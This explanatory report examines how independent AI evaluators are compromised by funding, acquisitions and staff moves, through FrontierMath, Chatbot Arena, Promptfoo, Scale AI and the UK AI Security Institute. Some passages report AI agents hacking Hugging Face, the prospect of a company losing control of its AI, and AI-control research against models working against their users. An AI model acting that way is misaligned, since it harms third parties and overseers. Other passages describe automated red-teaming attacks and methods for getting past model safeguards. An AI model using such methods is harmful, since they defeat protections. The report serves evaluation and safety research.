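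Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used this access to train o3, but had received no answer by publication. Elsewhere, OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development.

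Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including the competitors whose models it tested.

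Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, and it had not named the company to any contributors. The contract never stopped Epoch from telling them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them, so many mathematicians didn't know they were working for an AI developer.

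Some commenters on the post considered this more important than the disputed score. They thought contributors had probably hoped to help the public anticipate dangerous abilities, but had instead given a developer a tool for building them. A company that holds a good test can run it on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the questions. The verbal promise did not clearly rule this out. Several commenters urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but one contributor replied that he would still have no way to check whether OpenAI kept it.

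### o3's score, announced and retested

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which Epoch was still writing. Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that these problems already existed.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the finished set would not provide the test Glazer had described. OpenAI would own and receive the held-out problems, so o3 would never be tested on questions that nobody at the company had seen. Withholding the solutions made cheating more expensive, because OpenAI would have had to pay experts to work them out, but did not make it impossible.

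Epoch published its own test of o3 on April 18, 2025. The model solved close to 10% of the problems, less than half the share OpenAI had announced, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer on each problem or used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and submit answers. It may also have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. TechRepublic also said the model itself might have changed since December.

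The larger set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all the earlier problems and o3 had failed every new one, its score would have been:

45 ÷ 290 = 16%

So computing time, the scaffold or the model probably made a difference too. These are legitimate choices, but because of them a reader can't compare a developer's best result with an outsider's standard test.

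Better evidence on whether OpenAI had trained on the problems came later, from a set of 50 research-level problems called Tier 4. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private ones, and Epoch kept the other 20 and their solutions to itself, which addressed Romer's objection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two attempts, and that five of the eight were in the held-out set. The model therefore solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those that it had. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the matter, but the held-out set made the comparison possible.

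### Epoch's rules since 2025, and the errors in the problems

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. *Funders* also lists editorial independence among Epoch AI's criteria for choosing partners. When xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no nondisclosure agreement and published an unflattering score of 2% on Tier 4.

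Epoch's client list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The list gives no amounts for these contracts and may omit any under $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. Most of Epoch's money comes from donations. Coefficient Giving, a foundation, has provided about $48 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

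Disclosure did not correct the errors in FrontierMath's problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In the corrected version, released in June, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

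The errors probably lasted so long partly because hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could read FrontierMath's private problems. Mike Fast's baseball arithmetic, by contrast, was open for readers to check, and they could find a small mistake. The 2026 client list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, so OpenAI, which has an interest in the scores, apparently also paid for at least some of the checking.

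By then the benchmark had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% on the old version about a year earlier, though some of the increase may come from the corrections. Alongside endorsements from business customers, OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, calling Astra the "end of one era, start of another". Nothing suggests that his comment affected any score, but an evaluator that wants to look independent might prefer not to appear in a product launch.

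### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Contrary Research, which studies private technology companies. A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models produced them, and votes for the better one.

The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, the difference between two models gives the chance that voters will prefer one to the other:

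chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes in which voters pick a winner. With a 15-point lead, it should win only 52%. Users would hardly notice that difference, but a 15-point lead can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena's visitors keep asking new questions, so a developer can't train its model on a fixed answer key as it could with FrontierMath. But their votes measure which answers they like, and a confident, friendly answer may beat a correct one.

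Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the Berkeley team published the ranking code and released data from the site so that anyone could audit the leaderboard. In 2025 the project became a venture-funded company, LMArena, which is now called Arena. Its investors expect revenue, and the developers it ranks are natural customers because they want to know how people will like their next model.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

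In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a few large developers. These companies could test many versions of a model privately and choose which to release after seeing the scores. They could withdraw the others without disclosing their scores.

The most extreme case was Meta, which tested 27 private models in one month before it released Llama 4. One of the Llama 4 models, Maverick, then rose to second place, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. A likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

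Singh and colleagues also examined who received data from the site. Every vote gives a developer an example of what people ask and which answer they prefer. The site showed the big companies' closed models more often and removed fewer of them. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

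To test whether such data helped, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test made from Arena-style questions. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Because the test used the same kind of questions as the Arena data, the experiment does not show whether the model became more capable in general. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore raise its model's leaderboard rank without making the model much better at other tasks.

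Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models also appear on the site, so they had a stake in the argument. But their main complaint about private testing doesn't depend on their motives, because the effect of choosing the best of several scores follows from arithmetic.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer submits 10 equally good variants. Each variant's measured rating will be a little too high or too low by chance, because different people vote on different questions. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

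Any one variant then has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points too high. The chance that all ten do so is:

0.933^10 = 50%

So half the time, the best score will be at least 15 points too high. The average excess is also about 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations. With 27 variants, the average rises to about 20 points, or 2 standard deviations. If a competitor submits only one equally good model, its score is not inflated on average.

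The size of the bonus depends on the amount of noise. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's reply to one of the paper's charts, the researchers' simulation showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. LMArena objected that this gain came entirely from the amount of noise the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation of 50 identical models found an effect about a tenth as large.

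LMArena was probably closer to the truth on this point. The top score among 20 equally good variants is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 54 points. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 8 rating points. Choosing the best of 20 would then add about 15 points.

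Real variants also differ from one another. If Meta's 27 models had different styles, voters may really have liked the winner most. Its high score would then be accurate for that version but would mislead users about any other version they got.

### LMArena's reply

In its first public response, LMArena said it published scores only for models that their developers released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed because this did not address the main complaint. Developers could still submit dozens of models and publish only the best, which gave them a strong incentive to game the rankings. This practice also hid the other versions' results, which would have helped the public judge how good each developer was at building models.

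LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised several changes. The policy would state that every developer could test multiple variants before release, subject to the site's capacity. The site would mark models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the site would label the winner's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes after release.

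New votes do reduce the bias, as the company argued, because the luck that raised a variant's early score doesn't carry over to them. Suppose a model enters the leaderboard 12 points too high after 2,000 votes. If the next 2,000 votes are unbiased and count equally, the error falls to about 6 points. Ignoring all votes from before the release would remove the bias immediately. Under the promised rule, a developer that tested exactly 10 variants would avoid the label, although the best-scoring of the 10 is already rated well above its true level.

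Telling all developers that they may test several variants is fairer than letting only some of them know, but it still favors companies that can afford to build many. Outsiders can't correct for the selection among variants unless they know how many each developer tried, and none of these changes required the site to publish that number.

### Contamination and what a held-out set can fix

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes models' quick rise to the top of new benchmarks to their growing capability and to test questions probably ending up in their training data. Both raise the score, so outsiders cannot distinguish them by the score alone.

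A held-out set helps to detect contamination, which is a likely cause if a model does much better on questions its developer has seen. GPT-5 Pro passed this check. But the set is hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator must send the questions there. Epoch avoided this problem with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, by running it through another company "for data security". That service failed so often that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems. Epoch can't run a closed model such as Astra through another company in this way.

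Evaluators can also write a test from material that appeared after the model's training, as OpenAI did with its internal version of ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark and 39.0% on the newer flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Contamination may account for some of the difference, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need a model trained before the older flaws became public. Such a test also soon goes out of date, because the next model may train on the same material.

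Neither method helps when a model can really solve every problem in a test. Astra's score on Tier 4 is nearly perfect, so the test would be useless for measuring its successor even if every problem had been secret. Models can still improve on some older tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which OpenAI reports a score of 57.2% for Astra, but evaluators increasingly have to build new ones.

### What a new test costs

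Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic benchmarks as text-only questions that experts can answer within hours and software can grade. Models have become too good at these. Evaluators can instead use images, longer tasks, answers that need human judgement, or problems that no human can solve, but Epoch warns that such tests generally take more time and money.

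A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. In the spring of 2026, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the best score was 50% and that the benchmark's makers expected models to master it within a year or two. Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest tier that September, less than two years after FrontierMath's launch.

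Human grading adds a cost each time a new model is tested. In a recent round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions. But some good tests are still cheap. Epoch's staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the pieces, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each piece. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch thinks one person could still make an interesting test of this kind in a week.

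*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that Epoch released in September 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The benchmark therefore needs no human graders, and anyone can check a proof without trusting Epoch or the developer. Epoch can publish the whole test because there are no secret answers to protect.

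The model may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each conjecture, so one full run can cost:

68 × $300 = $20,400

Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI solved many of these as part of a release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's score was therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI could achieve outside the benchmark's rules. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same weakness, because an attacker may spend far more than $300.

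Proofs of those 17 conjectures can now enter the training data of later models, so Epoch leaves them out when it compares such models. This reduces the test to 51 conjectures.

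## Promptfoo and Scale AI: testing firms bought by AI developers

A developer can also buy a company that makes the tests. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws and other faults. Nine months earlier, Meta had bought almost half of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models on public leaderboards. LMArena had taken venture funding, but no developer it ranked had bought it.

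### How Promptfoo works

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading an AI engineering team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies is now*. He and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company in 2024.

In a typical test, the user writes a file that lists the questions, the models to test and what counts as a good answer. The software sends each question to each model and scores the replies. In 2025 Willison ran a set of questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, on models from several companies. Some replies passed if they contained the word "YES". For a question about a letter refusing benefits, a second model checked whether the answer mentioned an appeal or a fair hearing.

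In red teaming, the user describes what the application is for, and Promptfoo itself writes attacks to suit it, sends them and grades the replies. When an attack succeeds, the software analyses why and refines it to look for deeper weaknesses. An attack might get a customer service bot to reveal a database, or a homework tutor to give political opinions.

Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month. They added that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, relied on it. The Next Web gives a much lower figure of just over 30, but this dates from July 2025 and counts only companies running Promptfoo's enterprise platform.

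Most of these users were checking their own products, so Promptfoo was more a supplier of testing tools than an outside evaluator. But outside evaluators could also use its free software to compare developers' models. Promptfoo lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its users.

### What OpenAI promised and what has happened since

The companies did not disclose the price. Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Webster and D'Angelo wrote that it had grown to 23 people. OpenAI (2026) planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep serving existing customers and to support "a diverse range of providers and models".

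The public record through October 2026 is consistent with the promises about the software. Promptfoo still had its open-source licence in August, and the number of recorded changes to its code had grown from 8,187 in April to 8,699. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists a new release on May 28. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* still listed Anthropic, Google and Amazon as supported providers in July, and its October instructions used an Anthropic Claude model as an example grader. There is less evidence about how well OpenAI has treated paying customers.

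It is also unclear whether outsiders still contribute as much. The project had more than 248 contributors at the time of the purchase, but that total does not separate volunteers from employees. The staff could have made the 512 changes on their own.

Ecosyste.ms counted 1,947 forks in June. A fork is a copy of the code that someone else can change, and many people make one only to experiment or suggest a correction. There is no sign of a rival version with its own team, perhaps because users have had little reason to start one.

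OpenAI has meanwhile made Promptfoo more important to its own customers. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its existing testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30 as the shutdown date. Customers had to rebuild their tests and check that the new graders behaved like the old ones. In this case the purchase made tests easier to take elsewhere, because customers could store them with their own code and run them on their own computers, whereas Evals had kept everything on OpenAI's platform.

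### What an open-source licence protects

Promptfoo uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they keep the licence notice. OpenAI could release later versions on stricter terms, but anyone with a copy of the current version could still use and build on it. Fans of the hockey site Extra Skater had no such right when its owner took it down.

The licence does not require anyone to maintain the code. AI companies keep releasing models and changing how software connects to them, so an abandoned copy would soon stop working with the newest ones. Python programmers discussed this problem in the forum thread *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, after OpenAI bought Astral, another maker of open-source tools. One participant had copied the code of Astral's tool uv but still had to work out how to build it. Another pointed out that managing with an old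 version for a few months did not mean people could do so for the next five years.

The licence also does not give users the parts of Promptfoo that run on the company's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists tests that the free version cannot run on a user's own computer. These cover harmful content, bias, indirect prompt injection, and medical and financial applications, and include several methods for getting past a model's safeguards. A group that forked the code would have to write its own replacements for all of them.

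Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* shows that some tests already depended on the company's servers in January 2026, before OpenAI bought it. Usage limits applied even to people who supplied their own models. Those servers now belong to OpenAI rather than to a small company that did not sell a frontier model.

The change of owner also affects who receives the results. Unless a user has connected an OpenAI account or chosen another provider, the red-teaming tool sends the application's purpose, the attacks and the replies to Promptfoo's servers. A bank that used these settings to test an assistant running on Claude would send a record of the assistant's failures to a company owned by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The bank can avoid this by choosing a different grader and leaving out the tests that need the servers, or by paying for a version that runs entirely inside its own network.

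### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI pays contractors, many of them specialists, to write and grade material for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, in a deal that valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta's stake carries no voting rights, but Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. He took some colleagues with him and kept his seat on Scale's board.

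Some of Scale's other customers soon cut back. Reuters reported within days that Google, the largest of them, planned to leave, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. According to Reuters' sources, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were pulling back too. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale but said it had started months before the deal.

The business Scale lost was mostly in training data, and orders for such data can expose trade secrets. A developer that orders thousands of worked examples in organic chemistry, for instance, reveals what it wants its next model to learn. Reuters' sources said Meta's rivals left because they feared exposing their research plans to Meta. The departures are therefore weak evidence that anyone distrusted Scale's test results.

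Scale's tests came from its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which launched its leaderboards in 2024. To limit contamination, SEAL kept the questions private and ranked a model only if its developer had not encountered them before.

Scale also created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The exam has 2,500 public questions, mostly on specialist academic subjects, and another set that is kept private. Wang and Summer Yue, who led research at Scale, were among the exam's senior authors, and both went to Meta.

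Scale continued its leaderboards after the deal and added new tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks released in September 2025. OpenAI had stopped buying Scale's data but still used its tests, reporting its models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam. It could run the public questions itself without revealing its plans to Scale.

SEAL leaderboards with private questions require more trust, because Scale, which is 49% owned by Meta, holds the questions and does the scoring. A reader who suspects that Humanity's Last Exam favours Meta can read its public questions and run them on several companies' models. No one has shown that SEAL has favoured Meta's models, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if it did. Meta's rivals may also be less willing to let Scale test their models before release, which would limit SEAL to testing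 those models once they are on sale.

### The case for selling to a developer

Promptfoo's founders argued that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on the models. This is plausible for a company with 23 employees. Testers at OpenAI can help the people who train a model fix its weaknesses, rather than only reporting them or advising customers how to work around them, as outside testers do.

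More companies may also test their agents if the tests come with the platform. Frontier's early customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm, and OpenAI wants these customers' agents to work with internal databases and business software. A small team at such a company may never look for a separate red-teaming tool but might read a warning that appears while it builds an agent. Customers that would otherwise skip testing are better off with a test from a company that has a conflict of interest than with no test at all.

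The conflict of interest remains because a Frontier customer buys both the agent and the test of the agent from the same company. OpenAI also wants Frontier to produce records that help customers meet their legal and compliance obligations, so regulators might rely on those records too. A customer can reduce the risk by repeating the most important tests with another company's tool. This is easier while the free version of Promptfoo still works with every major model, because the customer can keep the same questions and change only the grader.

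### How to tell whether a bought tool favours its owner

A change in the grading would be the most direct evidence. Suppose human experts read 1,000 replies from an OpenAI model and 1,000 from a rival's, and find 100 unsafe replies in each set. If Promptfoo catches 60 of OpenAI's and 90 of the rival's, its reports will show these failure rates:

60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

90 ÷ 1,000 = 9%

The rival would look 50 percent worse, although the two models are equally unsafe. The grader might have had the same bias before the purchase, so this would not prove that OpenAI had changed anything. To check, an outsider would need to grade the same replies with a version from before March 2026. If the old version caught about 90 in each set, the bias would be new.

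This experiment is possible because the open-source licence lets anyone keep the old code. But the old code may rely on a grading model that its developer has since retired. For example, OpenAI plans to withdraw o3 and the original GPT-5 from its developer service on December 11, 2026. Using a grader with downloadable weights and saving the replies would help researchers repeat a test years later.

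Slower support for rivals' new models would be easier to notice. Users could compare later releases with Promptfoo's *Release Notes* from before the purchase, which show that it added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the same month, August 2025, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. If Promptfoo regularly took months to add new Claude and Gemini models but added OpenAI's at once, users would have good reason to suspect favouritism.

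The choice of attacks is harder to check. OpenAI could leave the grading unchanged but be slow to add attacks that work well on its own models. Researchers could look for this by listing newly published attacks, testing each on several companies' models and recording how long Promptfoo takes to include it. They would need many attacks, because a single delay could have an innocent cause. For attacks that run on Promptfoo's servers, researchers could see only the resulting prompts.

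OpenAI could also reserve its best new attacks for the paid product. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for enterprise customers alongside the free tool. Customers may use the service only on systems that they own or have authorisation to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to analyse or report flaws in anyone else's code. These terms are a sensible way to keep attackers from using the service, but they would also prevent an outside evaluator from using it to examine another company's software unless OpenAI agreed.

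## The UK AI Security Institute: evaluators moving in and out of AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so AI companies can't buy it the way OpenAI could buy Promptfoo, but they can hire its staff. The institute needs the same specialists as the companies do, and one of its most senior scientists came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The British government launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It had begun as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is now part of the government's science and technology department. In 2024 the institute described its safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

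Some of the institute's work requires people who can build defences as well as test them. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, gives examples in *Reflections on AISI*. Developers already had safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons, so staff could try to break those. Staff also began to study AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it worked against its users. No developer had such defences at the time, so staff had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

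### How the institute hires and pays technical staff

According to its *Careers* page, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens. Technical applicants take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews.

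Security vetting can still limit the work a recruit from abroad may do. Not every job requires it, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. A researcher who had just moved from San Francisco could join the institute but might have to wait to be eligible for some jobs.

Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. The careers page leaves the amounts to individual job adverts. The split affects pensions, because the institute contributes 28.97% of the base salary only. Suppose a tester earns £100,000, half of it as base salary and half as allowance. The institute would then pay this much into her pension each year:

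28.97% × £50,000 = £14,485

If the whole £100,000 were base salary, the pension contribution would be twice as large. The allowance lets the institute offer more cash without increasing that contribution.

The institute also advertises pre-release access to several developers' models, ample computing power and the freedom to do research without pressure to make a product. A developer can offer early access and computing power, but usually only for work on its own models.

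### What METR pays

Salaries at METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, give a rough idea of what testers can earn elsewhere. METR tells applicants that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs". In 2024 it advertised a research scientist job at $158,000 to $365,000. A job board's copy of an advert from March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), lists $285,548 to $503,116. Another copied advert, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists $250,000 to $450,000, with much higher pay possible for exceptional researchers.

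If the jobs in the 2024 and March 2026 adverts were similar, the bottom of the pay range rose by about 81% in two years and the top by about 38%. That would make it difficult for a government employer to compete for staff. METR wants applicants to think its pay is competitive, so it may overstate how well its salaries compare with those at the labs. Base salaries also leave out company shares, which a developer can offer but a nonprofit or government can't.

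METR does not accept funding from AI companies, although it uses free computing credits from them, so it pays salaries mainly from donations. UK AISI is one of its donors, which means the British government helps fund a nonprofit that may compete with the government's own institute for staff.

### Geoffrey Irving's move into government and out again

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, left DeepMind in December 2023, and started work at the institute the following April. He gives two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments needed to know which problems remained unsolved. He also thought he could achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. All but one of the people he consulted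 agreed that the institute was the better choice.

Irving also felt relieved to leave. Safety work at an AI company can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He believed the benefits were often worth this risk, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

In his first few days at the institute, colleagues asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, which came out of an international AI summit in South Korea. At first he mostly gave technical advice on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he was advising most of the institute's research teams.

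About two years after he started as the institute's chief scientist, Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit rather than join an AI developer. The nonprofit would research alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He planned to keep advising the institute, and in his farewell essay he invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

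### People who left developers for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would soon join METR. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic after three years, alarmed by what he had seen there. Benton had meant to explain his decision later, but he published his reasons that week.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition makes every frontier developer, not just Anthropic, put too little effort into safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

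He would like to hold AI progress to roughly its current pace, but doubts that politicians will act while only the companies can see what their systems are doing. He thinks a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever finding out. He hopes METR can change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. He also wants developers to disclose more about the pace of progress, report safety incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments.

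METR also recruited Josh Engels from Google DeepMind and Ryan Greenblatt from another nonprofit. Both are now on METR's list of technical staff, as is Tom Cunningham, who came from OpenAI. Greenblatt did not come from a developer, so his move should not count as a gain for outside evaluation as a whole.

Other former OpenAI staff run evaluation organisations. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), he now leads AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026. Page Hedley, once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, worked for a university research centre and a charity before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

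### Recent employers and job talks

An evaluator who has just left a developer may still have friends there or hold a grudge. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the previous job. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

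Bak-Coleman's examples include Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. METR credited Cunningham in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention that he had recently worked at OpenAI. Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a report for the evaluator Transluce on tests of the same model. Bak-Coleman does not show that either man's past work affected the results.

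In a third case, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed the talks in its report, which Bak-Coleman links to, but the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was still "No". Talks about a future job are more worrying than a past job because the finance studies found favouritism mainly towards a checker's future employer.

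### What the known cases can't show

These cases are too few to establish a trend, and they probably overrepresent people who left AI companies. Someone who leaves an AI company for an outside evaluator may want to explain the decision publicly, as Irving and Benton did, while an evaluator who takes a better-paid job at an AI company has less reason to do so.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps staff and financial ties between AI companies, members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each connection can be traced to a source. However, Bak-Coleman made the map with extensive help from AI, calls it "by no means exhaustive", and does not give a total number of moves.

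A useful count would also include evaluators who never changed jobs, to show whether three moves came from a group of ten people or three hundred. METR names 25 technical staff but does not give their former employers. Researchers could look these up on LinkedIn, as one study of credit-rating analysts did, then do the same for former staff and for other evaluation organizations, including UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the nonprofit Apollo Research. Job titles would matter too, because a lawyer and a red-teamer take different knowledge with them when they leave.

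### Whether evaluators think too much alike

An evaluator who has never worked for a developer may still share its assumptions. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva raised this concern in September 2026 in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they argue that many evaluators and frontier company employees move in the same social and professional circles and belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks. Bogen and colleagues fear an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken outside scrutiny.

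Suppose three evaluators examine a model, and each misses 20% of its serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that all three miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But if all three evaluators look in the same places and miss the same flaws, the share is still 20%.

Benton's essay illustrates how such a blind spot could develop even among critics of the companies. He criticizes developers harshly, but his main fear, like that of many of his former colleagues, is that people will lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves. He mentions that Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Evaluators and developers who agree on this danger may both focus on it and neglect other problems, such as how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants.

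Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where a system will be used. For some tests, that would mean accessibility experts and people with disabilities. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in who gets to do this work, but their point about missing expertise is sound.

The argument for hiring former AI company employees is that they may know which internal records exist, which tests their colleagues distrusted and what staff tend to skip before a deadline. An outsider with a few weeks of access might never think to ask about these. METR's 2024 job advert listed experience at a frontier lab as a bonus.

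Irving's career gives some support to both sides. His experience at two developers helped him advise a government, but it also narrowed his view. At DeepMind he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He changed his mind after working elsewhere, so former employees can lose such blind spots.

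People who fear the same danger can also disagree about whether evaluation helps. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* reflects the views of ControlAI, a group whose work has centred on experts' warnings of human extinction. The essay argues that evaluations do harm by taking the burden of proof away from AI companies, and that evaluation organisations are less independent than they claim. Someone with these views could usefully criticise an evaluator's report, but a developer is unlikely to invite them to write one.

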